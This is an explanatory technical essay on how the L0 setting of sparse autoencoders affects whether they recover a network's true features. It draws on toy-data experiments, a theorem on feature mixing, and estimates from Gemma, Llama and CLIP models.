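A narrow SAE may not learn the most common features. Leaving out a perpendicular feature increases the reconstruction error by the feature's frequency times its average squared magnitude when it fires. Omitting a feature that fires on 1 per cent of tokens with magnitude 4 adds 0.16, while omitting one that fires on 10 per cent with magnitude 1 adds only 0.10. An SAE with room for only one of them should learn the rarer feature, which would make its L0 0.01 instead of 0.1. The best L0 for a given width therefore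 depends on magnitudes as well as frequencies.

### Features that form curves

So far we have treated each feature as a single direction, but some features may be curves or surfaces. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, found a group of GPT-2 SAE latents whose combined output forms a circle representing the days of the week. Each SAE latent has a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent such a circle.

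Suppose an SAE has n latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on its offset, and a feature can take any position on that circle. With two neighbouring latents active, the SAE can reconstruct any point exactly. With only one active, the squared error is largest halfway between two neighbouring latents, where it equals sin²(180°/n).

| Latents on the circle | Largest error with one active |
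|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 14.6% |
| 16 | 3.8% |
| 32 | 1.0% |

If we accept an error of up to 5 per cent, this one feature needs two active latents in an SAE with 8 latents on the circle, but only one in an SAE with 16. On a sphere, exact reconstruction generally takes three active latents, but one is enough if we again accept a small error and the latents tile the sphere finely enough.

For straight features, extra latents can go unused. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. By his analysis, adding another latent would always lower the loss for a full circle under an L1 penalty, because every point on the circle lies in its own direction from the offset. The days of the week are a milder case because they occupy only seven positions, which seven latents could cover.

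*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* considers features that lie on manifolds, such as circles. A wider SAE could then use most of its extra latents to add detail to features that a narrower one already covers. If 100 of a token's 200 active features lay on circles, the token could have from 200 to 300 active latents, depending on how finely the SAE tiled the circles.

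Counting each circle once would remove this dependence on the tiling, but it would first require working out which latents belong to the same circle. L0 instead counts every active latent separately.

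## Toy data in which the right number is known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on activation vectors they built from features they chose. They could therefore set an SAE's L0 below, at or above the true average number of active features, and compare every direction it learned with the true feature directions.

The toy data follows the linear model closely. In most experiments, all the features are at right angles to each other. For each vector, a random process switches each feature on or off and gives every active feature a magnitude that varies a little around an average. The process can also make two features fire together more or less often than they would by chance, and the results depend heavily on these correlations.

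### Five features, two active at a time

The smaller dataset has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40 per cent of vectors, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. If the correlation is between their on-off states, feature 0 is active on 64 per cent of the vectors that contain feature 1 and on 24 per cent of the rest.

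A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change would come from the training objective rather than an unlucky start. The latents for features 1 to 4 moved away from the correct directions. Each picked up a positive component of feature 0 and of no other feature. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the same latents picked up a negative component of feature 0 instead.

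If feature 0 is "red" and feature 1 is "triangle", the "triangle" latent shifts toward "red triangle" when triangles are usually red, and toward "triangle minus red" when they usually aren't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry more about the negative case because many concepts in language exclude one another. A latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative "Harry Potter" component.

The mixing grew as the correlation moved away from zero in either direction, and as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7 the latents were too deformed to compare with the features. With a correlation of zero, there was no mixing even at an L0 of 1.8. When the features overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition, the same pattern appeared at an L0 of 1.9, but with more noise.

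They call this a form of feature hedging, a term from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). In that earlier work, the SAE had too few latents to give every feature its own. Here it has enough latents but can't activate enough of them at once. In both cases, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by adding some of a missing feature to the latents of related features. Absorption also mixes features, but it results from the pressure for sparsity, whereas hedging results from the reconstruction error.

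### Fifty features, eleven active at a time

The larger dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a random pattern of positive and negative correlations. The most common feature is active on about 35 per cent of vectors and the rarest on 5 per cent, and the true L0 is 11. (The listed probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the actual firing rates were probably a little higher.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures with no obvious relation to the correlations.

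These two failures probably have different causes. An SAE with too low an L0 has to leave something out, and mixing features reduces the resulting error. An SAE with too high an L0 can reconstruct the data perfectly in many ways, so minimising the error no longer singles out the true features. For example, it could rebuild a plain "red" vector, (1, 0), by adding 0.625 of the direction (0.8, 0.6) to 0.625 of (0.8, −0.6), using two latents where one would do. At the correct L0, the extra latent would take the place of one needed for another feature, but an L0 of 18 leaves room for both.

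### The correct dictionary loses on error

To see why training at an L0 of 5 leads to the wrong dictionary, the researchers built an SAE from the true features and let it activate only five latents per vector. Its mean squared error on 100,000 vectors was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. Training minimises this error, so it moves the SAE away from the true features even when the SAE starts with them.

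An error of 4.88 is about what we should expect. The correct SAE leaves out about six of the 11 active features. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations, so the omitted features mostly have magnitudes a little below 1, and each adds about 0.8 to the error.

Mixing may not explain the whole gap between 4.88 and 2.73. The correct SAE also had no decoder bias (the learned offset b_dec), so it couldn't add back the average of what it left out. A rough calculation suggests that a suitable bias would lower its error to about 4.1, which would still leave most of the trained SAE's advantage.

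The researchers then compared trained SAEs with the correct SAE at a range of L0s. At L0s below 11, the trained SAEs always explained more variance than the correct one. At L0s of 1 and 2, they explained more than twice as much, although their latents barely resembled the true features. A researcher who judged SAEs by their tradeoff curves would therefore reject the correct SAE.

This problem also affects choosing an SAE by description length. To reach an error of 2.73, the correct dictionary would need about seven active latents, while the mixed one needs five. At equal width and precision, the mixed dictionary would probably have the shorter description. A researcher who tolerates this much error could therefore choose the wrong features.

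### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give a proof for the simplest case. Suppose there are only two features, "red" and "triangle", each with magnitude 1. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one per vector. It uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no biases. The "triangle" latent stays fixed on its feature, while the other is a mixture:

l₁ = (α × red + (1 − α) × triangle) / √(α² + (1 − α)²)

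At α = 1, this is the correct "red" latent. At α = 0.5, it is the diagonal "red triangle".

Suppose 40 per cent of vectors contain only the red feature, 40 per cent contain both red and triangle, and 20 per cent contain neither. The average number of active features per vector is then 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, more than the one latent allowed.

| | Error on plain red | Error on red triangles | Average error |
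|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions (α = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Mixed direction (α = 0.6) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent slightly increases the error on plain red vectors and greatly reduces it on red triangles. Its average error is 0.154, close to the minimum of about 0.153 with the other latent fixed.

The example is slightly artificial because "triangle" never occurs alone, which makes the fixed latent useless. An SAE free to choose both directions could reach zero error by using "red" for plain red vectors and the diagonal for red triangles. That dictionary is also wrong about the features, so the conclusion holds. It holds even when triangles sometimes occur alone. If plain red, plain triangles and red triangles each made up 30 per cent of vectors, tilting the "red" latent would still reduce the error from 0.30 to about 0.11.

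### The general theorem

The paper extends this to any number of perpendicular features. Suppose a TopK SAE has the correct dictionary and, again, no biases. If on some vectors latent i fires and feature j is active, but feature j's latent is not among the top k, then the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so arbitrarily small changes to it can lower the error.

To prove this, tilt latent i slightly toward feature j, so that its direction becomes f_i + εf_j, rescaled to length one. With magnitudes of 1 and ε = 0.1, the squared error along these two directions changes as follows:

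- If feature j is active but its latent is off, the error falls from 1 to 0.80.
- If feature j is absent, the error rises from 0 to 0.01.
- If both latents fire, the error rises from 0 to 0.02.

The benefit is proportional to ε, while the costs are proportional to ε². Making ε small enough therefore guarantees a net benefit, however rarely feature j is left out. In symbols, the slope of the average error at ε = 0 is

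−2 × P(A) × E[m_i m_j | A]

where A is the event that latent i fires and feature j is active but left out, P(A) is its probability, and the last factor is the average product of the two magnitudes when it happens.

The condition concerns individual vectors, not the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that in the two-feature case the true L0 exceeds 1 whenever the features sometimes fire together, but it can be lower. If each feature fires alone on 10 per cent of vectors and both fire on another 10 per cent, the true L0 is 0.4. The theorem still applies, because some vectors have two active features and the SAE can use only one latent.

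For a TopK SAE, the theorem therefore predicts mixing even when k equals the true L0. If the five features fired independently, 32 per cent of vectors would have more than two active features, and TopK with k = 2 would omit at least one active feature from each. BatchTopK largely avoids this because the number of latents it activates can vary between vectors.

### Where the theorem and the experiments disagree

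The theorem also implies positive mixing for independent features, and even for anti-correlated ones that sometimes occur together, but the five-feature SAE showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at −0.4. The implication follows because both features are active with positive magnitudes on the vectors where A happens, so the product of their magnitudes is positive. The slope is therefore always negative, and the error always falls when latent i tilts toward feature j.

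A remark after the proof is meant to reconcile them with the argument that correlation sets the sign of the average product, so anti-correlated features reverse the tilt. That can't be right, because the average product of positive numbers is never negative.

The missing decoder bias may account for the difference. This explanation is an inference from the published experiments and a short calculation, and it appears in neither paper.

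The evidence comes from the earlier hedging experiments, where Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features. Feature 1 was active on 25 per cent of vectors and feature 2, independently, on 20 per cent. The latent learned feature 1 without any of feature 2. The decoder bias learned feature 2 instead, with a magnitude of 0.2, the average amount of feature 2 in a vector.

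Suppose more generally that the bias contains an amount β of feature 2 and the latent adds a further amount ε whenever it fires. The reconstruction then contains β + ε of feature 2 when feature 1 is active, and β when it isn't. The best guess under squared error is the average, so

β = P(feature 2 | no feature 1)

ε = P(feature 2 | feature 1) − P(feature 2 | no feature 1)

The latent has to supply only the difference that feature 1 makes, and this difference has the same sign as the correlation. Without a bias, β is zero and ε is P(feature 2 | feature 1), which can't be negative.

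Chanin and colleagues tested four relations between the features, so we can compare both versions of the calculation with what their SAEs learned.

| Relation | Frequency of feature 2 with / without feature 1 | Predicted mixing, no bias | Predicted mixing, with bias | Mixing in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | +0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | 20% / 0% | +0.2 | +0.2 | Positive |
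| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | +0.2 | +0.1 | Positive |
| Anti-correlated | 10% / 20% | +0.1 | −0.1 | Negative |

The version of the calculation with a bias gets every sign right, and it gets the size roughly right in the one case where the paper gives a number. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent's similarity to feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to feature 1. The calculation gives a ratio of 0.2, or 0.24 if the encoder tilts along with the decoder.

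In the positively correlated case, the latent was mixed with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but clean with 0.1. Adding some of feature 2 makes the latent fire slightly more often, and a strong sparsity penalty prevents this. A stronger penalty didn't help in the anti-correlated case, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more. BatchTopK has no such penalty, so it lacks this protection against positive mixing.

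In the five-feature data, feature 0 does have its own latent, but at an L0 of 1.8 the SAE sometimes has to leave the feature out. When it does, the same reasoning should apply. The bias can supply a little of feature 0 by default, and the other latents can add to that or subtract from it, depending on the correlation. Feature 0 is also the natural one to leave out, because all four other features carry information about it.

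BatchTopK probably matters here as well as the bias. It keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so whether feature 0 is kept barely depends on what else is in the same vector. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents for each vector, so feature 0 is more likely to be dropped when another latent fires. Some positive mixing might therefore appear in TopK SAEs even for independent features.

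An easy way to test both ideas is to train the five-feature SAE at zero correlation, once with its biases fixed at zero and once with TopK. If the explanation is right, positive mixing should appear in both runs. It would also mean that a low L0 corrupts an SAE only if the features are correlated or compete for places, whereas the theorem suggests that a low L0 is enough. This difference may matter little for language models, since few concepts occur independently of all others.

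### Decoder similarity

Since a wrong L0 mixes the same features into many latents, those latents should become more similar to one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to measure this with decoder similarity:

c_dec = (1 / (h(h − 1)/2)) × Σ_{i<j} |cos(W_i, W_j)|

where h is the number of latents and W_i is the dictionary direction of latent i. The sum runs over all pairs, so c_dec is the average absolute cosine between two directions. We can compute it without knowing the true features.

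If latents i and j contain amounts γ_i and γ_j of the same extra feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is γ_i × γ_j. Suppose that in the five-feature case, latents 1 to 4 each contain 0.3 of feature 0, and latent 0 is still correct. The four pairs that include latent 0 have a cosine of 0.3, and the other six have 0.09, so their mean, c_dec, is 0.174. The correct dictionary has a c_dec of zero. Because c_dec uses absolute cosines, negative components raise it too.

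On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was also roughly lowest there when the 50 features had only 40 dimensions and so had to overlap. On SAEs with only 25 latents, its minimum moved to the lower L0 described in the last section.

An earlier version of the paper used a different measure, the nth decoder projection. For a batch of b vectors, it projects each vector onto every dictionary direction, sorts all the projections from largest to smallest, and takes the one in position n × b. If n is well above the number of active features, this projection belongs to a latent that should be off, so it should be near zero if the latents are clean and larger if they are mixed. On the same data, this measure was also lowest at an L0 of 11, for both n = 12 and n = 18. It was nearly flat just above 11 and rose more clearly below, so it would have been better at detecting an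 L0 that is too low than one slightly too high.

A low c_dec doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, however. The directions "red plus triangle" and "red minus triangle" are perpendicular, so a dictionary made of these two has a c_dec of zero, just like one made of "red" and "triangle". The theory behind the measure covers only the case where several latents share an extra feature, which is what hedging produces. It doesn't explain why c_dec should also rise when L0 is too high, and the evidence for that rise is experimental.

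The measure also works best if the true features are close to perpendicular. If "scientist" and "physicist" have similar directions in the network, the correct dictionary includes both directions, and a dictionary that left one out might score better.

### Starting too high or too low

Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to the right value is safer than starting too low and raising it. In a related experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, researchers gradually lowered k from 10 to 2 during training. At high k, the latents for rare features were the worst. At k = 5 the SAE had learned all the features perfectly, and below 5 the latents for common features began to get worse.

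Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that an SAE that has been below the true L0 can stay permanently in a poor solution, so they advise starting too high and lowering L0 slowly. They built an automatic search on this principle. Every 100 training steps, it changes L0, estimates whether c_dec went up or down, and adjusts L0 accordingly, with a slight bias toward lower values to get across the flat region above the minimum. The search worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A change in L0 takes many steps to affect c_dec, so the search easily overshoots.

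JumpReLU SAEs partly avoid the need for a search because their L0 stayed near 11 on the plateau described in the last section. The form of the penalty helps explain this plateau. If a latent's dictionary direction has length one, the latent adds tanh(c × a) to the penalty, where a is its activation and c is a constant. This function levels off at 1. With c = 4, the value the researchers used for language models, an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96 and an activation of 1.5 adds 1.00, so each active latent adds almost the same amount.

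With a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, a latent should stay on as long as its feature's magnitude exceeds √λ. In the 50-feature data, magnitudes had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so nearly all were above 0.55. Since 0.55 is about √0.3, a latent for a real feature should stay on for any λ up to about 0.3.

It is also possible to recover the features without hitting the true L0 exactly. In the 20-feature experiment, the researchers trained one SAE on two reconstruction errors at once:

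loss = error at k = 4 + λ × error at k = 8

where λ is now the weight on the second error. The true L0 of 5 lies between the two. With λ = 1, feature 0 got its own latent, but the others still contained some of it. With λ = 20, the SAE recovered all the features. The researchers suggest that each error corrects the other's weakness. The error at k = 8 makes hedging costly, because there are enough latents to do without it, while the error at k = 4 rules out solutions that waste latents.

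Instead of one unknown number, a researcher using the method has to choose three: a k below the true L0, a k above it, and a weight λ between them. Here the researchers knew the true features, so they could see that λ = 1 was too small.

### When the right L0 is not enough

Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which train nested dictionaries of increasing width) explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. In another version, where feature frequencies varied, every type of SAE found only the most frequent features.

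This dataset is much more crowded than the one with 50 features in 100 dimensions. Even if its directions were spread as evenly as possible, the Donoho–Elad condition would guarantee a unique code for at most five active features. The estimated limit for basis pursuit, about 14, is also below 20. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK succeeded in one version. But BatchTopK's perfect result at the true L0 may depend on data that is easy in other respects.

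*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) studied toy data in which some features occur only with others. None of the 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the SAEs activated about ten times as many latents as there were active features, and the typical feature's best match had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of penalty, width and nesting, so other settings might do better. But a sparsity penalty doesn't always bring L0 close to the true value, although it did for the JumpReLU SAEs.

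An SAE can also recover the features at an L0 that is too high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a small network that represented 22 of 32 features well in eight dimensions. If the sparsity setting of 0.95 means each feature was off 95 per cent of the time, about 1.6 features were active at a time on average. TopK SAEs with k = 4 still recovered all 22 features in each of three runs. At k = 13 they recovered only about 11 per cent, although their reconstruction error was very low.

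The test was lenient, because the SAEs had 128 latents and a feature counted as recovered if any one of them matched it, even if the others were mixtures. k = 13 is also too high for almost any purpose, because it makes more latents active than there are dimensions. But the result at k = 4 suggests that an SAE with many spare latents can still recover the features when its L0 is well above the true one.

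### What the toy data assumes

The toy experiments support the claim that if activation vectors are sums of discrete linear features that are often correlated, and the SAE has a latent for each feature, then L0 has a right value and setting it lower makes the SAE learn the wrong features. This refutes the view that any sufficiently low L0 is equally valid, at least for data of this kind.

The experiments don't show that language models produce data of this kind. The recipe explicitly switches each feature on or off, so the number 11 existed before anyone trained an SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they considered only linear features. The 50-feature data also lacks a long tail of weak features that would blur the difference between on and off.

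A minimum of c_dec in a language model would be better evidence of a true L0 if SAEs trained on data without discrete features had no such minimum. The same is true of a knee in the tradeoff curve.

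## Estimates from Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for the right L0 in two small language models, where there is no list of the true features to check the answer against. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, using three seeds at each L0. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared the SAEs on decoder similarity (the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions) and on how well their latents predict labelled properties of text.

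### The knee near 200

The decoder similarity curves for Gemma and Llama have similar shapes, starting high at a low L0 and falling until a knee near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their curves as relatively flat from the correct L0 upward. In the toy data, similarity was high at a low L0 because many latents contained pieces of the same features, so they interpret the knee as the point where an SAE has enough active latents to keep the features apart.

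On its own, this would be weak evidence, because the position of a knee can depend on how far the plot extends and how its axes are scaled. The second measurement gives a peak instead, which stays at the same L0 however the axes are scaled. It uses sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a labelled property of a text from only a few latents, so an SAE with a clean latent for the property should do well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used more than 100 such tasks, collected by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), and found that performance peaked near the knee.

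The two measurements also use different information. Decoder similarity is computed from the dictionary alone, while probing uses labels and ignores the angles between the dictionary's directions. If an L0 of 200 stood out only because of a quirk in one measurement, there would be no obvious reason for it to stand out in the other.

The estimate of about 200 in both models could mean that both networks use about 200 features per token, or that SAEs of this size trained in this way work best at about that L0. Gemma and Llama come from different companies, but their activation vectors have similar lengths, at 2,304 and 2,048 entries, so an L0 of 200 is about 9 per cent of the dimensions in Gemma and 10 per cent in Llama. The SAEs also had the same width, design and training text. Testing a model with much longer activation vectors would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

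### Layer 12 and the type of SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and around 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

Both estimates are for the same layer of the same network, so the difference must come from the SAEs, how they were trained, or noise in the measurement. The estimates differ by 50 to 100, so if layer 12 has a true L0, at least one of them is off by 25 or more. That gap is modest compared with the range of L0s people use, from about 10 to several hundred, but it makes 200 only a rough figure.

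The authors acknowledge that the minima are broad and that the match with probing is imperfect at high L0s. Some breadth is what we should expect from the way decoder similarity works. Even unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions have small cosines, which average about 0.017 in size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic mixing to dominate this background, but that depends on how much mixing there is. Suppose that every latent contains the same amount of one extra feature and that the directions are otherwise random:

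| Amount of the extra feature in each latent | Decoder similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 |

Heavy mixing clearly raises decoder similarity, but mixing of 0.1 or less hardly changes it. The measure is even less sensitive when only some latents are affected. If a tenth of the latents contain 0.3 of the extra feature, only about 1 per cent of all pairs consist of two affected latents, and decoder similarity rises by about 4 per cent. The latents may therefore not be equally clean across a flat stretch of the curve.

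### Too high for some latents and too low for others

Decoder similarity is a single average, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted histograms of projections at L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 to see more of what changes with L0. A projection measures how far an activation vector points along one dictionary direction. They calculated projections for every latent, active or not.

Most latents are unrelated to any given token, so if the latents are clean, the histogram should have a tall, narrow peak at zero. Mixed latents widen that peak. For example, the French poetry latent with its negative "Harry Potter" component would have a sizeable negative projection on every passage about Harry Potter.

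The nth decoder projection, the earlier measure from the same work, is a point on the upper side of this histogram. For layer 12 it was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n the researchers chose, so the upper side is closest to zero in that range. Projections spread further at a much lower or higher L0, probably for the same reasons as in the toy data, where mixing features improved reconstruction at a low L0 and many reconstructions were equally good at a high L0. An L0 of 2,000 allows especially many equally good reconstructions because it is close to the number of dimensions.

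Based on the histogram at 750, the authors suggest that a BatchTopK SAE can have an L0 that is too high and too low at the same time. This is possible because L0 is the sum, over all latents, of the fraction of tokens on which each latent fires. With 32,768 latents, an L0 of 200 means that the average latent fires on 0.6 per cent of tokens, and an L0 of 750 means 2.3 per cent. Even if the average is right or too high, some latents can fire too often and others too rarely.

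BatchTopK makes this more likely because it effectively has one threshold for all latents. Suppose latent A has a raw activation of 1.0 when its feature is present, and often 0.4 when it is absent because of overlapping features. Latent B has 0.3 when its feature is present and never more than 0.1 otherwise. To detect their features correctly, A needs a threshold above 0.4 and B needs one below 0.3, so no shared threshold works for both. At a threshold of 0.35, for example, A often fires when its feature is absent, and B never fires.

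If each feature is present on 10 per cent of tokens, these two latents should add 0.20 to L0. If A fires correctly on 10 per cent of tokens and wrongly on another 10 per cent, while B never fires, they still add 0.20, so L0 is correct even though both latents are wrong.

An SAE can partly avoid this by raising B's encoder bias, a learned offset added to B's raw activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK SAEs rely on these biases much more heavily than JumpReLU SAEs. But a higher bias also makes B's activation larger whenever it fires, and the decoder uses that activation to rebuild the vector.

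JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold, and in the version the authors used, the thresholds are trained with the rest of the SAE. These thresholds became more varied as L0 rose, which fits the authors' explanation for why JumpReLU SAEs handle high L0s better. The average threshold also rose with L0, which is more surprising because a higher threshold should turn latents off. The authors suggest that the increase only offsets encoder biases that rise at the same time.

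This might explain why the two estimates for layer 12 differ. If a shared threshold makes some latents fire too often before others fire enough, a BatchTopK SAE should start to get worse at a lower L0 than a JumpReLU SAE. In that case, 250 to 300 could be the better estimate. Finding out would require comparing the individual latents.

None of this rules out a definite average number of active features. A correct dictionary would need the right firing rate for each latent, and those rates add up to L0. But countless sets of wrong rates also add up to an L0 of 200, so finding the right L0 would at most rule out many bad SAEs.

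### What changed between versions

The work has changed a good deal since its first version in August 2025, which covered only BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b because training SAEs at so many L0s takes a lot of compute. That version estimated the correct L0 at around 200 to 250. A later version added Llama and JumpReLU SAEs but still used the nth decoder projection as its main measure. It presented decoder similarity as an alternative that was neither inherently better nor worse.

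The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 made decoder similarity the main measure. It is simpler to use because it needs no activation vectors and no choice of n. The old measure required researchers to pick an n well above a reasonable guess at the L0 they were trying to find. The ICML version also added the proof that a low L0 favours mixing for any number of perpendicular features, and an argument for why mixing raises decoder similarity.

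Chanin and Garriga-Alonso became more cautious about some points between the August 2025 and ICML versions of their paper. In August, they did not expect other types of SAE to behave meaningfully differently. In the ICML version, they reported notable differences between BatchTopK and JumpReLU at high L0s. Both versions describe the automatic search for L0, but only the ICML version mentions that the tuning required for this search limits its usefulness.

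The central claim of both versions is that SAEs need the correct L0 to learn the correct features, and both give an L0 of 200 to 250 for layer 12. The ICML version keeps this range in an appendix, although its JumpReLU estimate reaches 300.

The evidence covers only a few layers, including layer 20 of Gemma, where the authors repeated both measurements. They did not test TopK SAEs, but expect the results to apply to them because TopK and BatchTopK are so similar. That may be too optimistic, because their theorem predicts mixing in TopK SAEs even when k equals the true L0.

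A larger gap is that the appendices vary dictionary width only in toy data, where a narrower dictionary had a lower best L0. Without the same experiment on Gemma, we can't tell whether the best L0 levels off near 200 as dictionaries get wider, or would double in one ten times as wide.

### The L0 of released SAEs

If the estimate is right, many existing SAEs have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the publicly available SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs, had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have this problem.

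The paper's evidence for this is most direct for SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with about 32,000 latents. Extending it to other models, layers and widths means assuming that the right L0 is also well above 100 there. The paper's results for Llama and for other Gemma layers give this some support, but a narrow SAE on a smaller model could have a much lower best L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite two earlier studies, one by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAEs with a low L0 performed worse on practical tasks. This matters because many people choose a low L0 on the assumption that sparser latents are easier to interpret. The studies suggest only that an L0 can be too low, not that the best value is 200.

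### Concept matching on images

A different criterion gives a much lower number for a different kind of model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) studied SAEs trained on vectors from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with each vector describing a whole image. It used two collections of labelled images. CUB has bird photographs labelled with attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

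For each label, the researchers looked for a latent, or a group of up to three, that was active on the images with that label and inactive on the rest. They scored each match with F1, which combines two fractions: how many of the images that activate the latents have the label, and how many of the images with the label activate the latents. If 100 images show a striped breast, and a latent is active on 120 images, including 80 of those, the fractions are 0.67 and 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. They then subtracted the score of an untrained SAE, because some latents in a large dictionary match labels well by chance.

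They trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents at k = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. On the bird photographs, the score peaked at k = 16 and 32, then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, it stayed about the same up to k = 32, then fell.

Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one labelled respect, such as a bird's breast changed from solid to spotted or an umbrella removed from a street scene. The latents that match the label should then switch on or off. This worked best at k = 32 for the edited scenes. Results for the edited birds were less consistent. They were best at small k, partly recovered at larger k, and were erratic when each label had only one latent. The researchers recommend a k of 16 to 32 overall.

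This is far below 200, but the two numbers are compatible, because a vector for a whole bird photograph and a vector for one token of text may contain different numbers of features. One dictionary is also 32 times as wide as the other, and 32 of 1,024 latents (3.1 per cent) is a larger share than 200 of 32,768 (0.6 per cent).

The study is more useful for showing how a criterion can influence the best k. Klotz and colleagues chose 32 as their default because it is the average number of labelled attributes in a CUB image. That average depends on which attributes the dataset's designers chose to label. If they had left out colours, it would have been lower, even though CLIP would have been the same.

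The scoring can also favour a particular k. It counts a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. With 1,024 latents, the average latent fires on 3.1 per cent of images at k = 32 and on 12.5 per cent at k = 128. If a label applies to 3 per cent of images, a latent that fires on 12.5 per cent can't score above 0.39, even if it catches every image with the label, because three-quarters of the images that activate it don't have the label. A latent that fires this often could score almost perfectly on a label that applies to 12 per cent of images. All else being equal, the best k should therefore rise with the frequency of the labels.

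However, the number of labels per image can't be the whole explanation. COCO's labels are fewer and broader than CUB's, but the edited scenes still gave their best results at k = 32. Something about CLIP's vectors, or about training TopK SAEs of this width on them, may also favour a k in this range.

### A result that barely depends on L0

Other results hardly change with L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared which latents activate when Gemma-3-27B, a larger and newer Google model, reads the same content in different forms. The main experiments used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20.

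For each pair of texts, Karne divided the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase scored 0.39 on average, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Pairs that differed less scored higher. The same Serbian sentence in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets scored 0.73, an English sentence and its English paraphrase 0.63, and the same sentence in Serbian and Russian 0.50. Karne reports that the pattern held across different values of L0 and width.

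The score is a ratio, so it can stay the same while the counts change. A stable score therefore doesn't show that the choice of L0 matters little. If each of two texts activates 14 latents and they share 8, the score is 8/20, or 0.40. If each activates 140 and they share 80, the score is still 0.40.

Mixed latents wouldn't necessarily lower the score either. A latent for "red triangle" should fire on both the English and the Russian description of a red triangle, even if the network represents the colour and the shape separately. Karne's comparison tests whether latents respond to the same content in different languages, and an SAE can pass that test even if its latents don't match the features the network uses.

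The same study also tested automatically written labels for individual latents, and those results could depend more on L0. Latents labelled for some content missed that content in Serbian up to four times as often as in English. Karne attributes this to the languages and alphabets the model saw most in training. If an L0 of 10 to 20 is too low for this model, mixed latents might also contribute, since a short label is less likely to describe a mixture correctly. The study reports robustness to L0 only for the overlap between texts.

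### The network's number or the task's

An L0 that works well for probing may differ from the number of features the network uses. Suppose a network has 200 active features on a token, and the property we want to predict is represented by the fiftieth strongest. An SAE with the correct dictionary but only 10 active latents would leave that feature out, and the probe would fail. Probing can therefore get worse at a low L0 because information is missing, even if no latent mixes features.

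A researcher could tell these causes apart by taking the SAE trained at an L0 of 200, keeping only its 10 largest activations on each token, and repeating the probing tasks. If this truncated SAE did about as badly as the SAE trained at an L0 of 10, missing information would explain most of the decline. If it did much better, the SAE trained at an L0 of 10 would probably have learned worse directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue.

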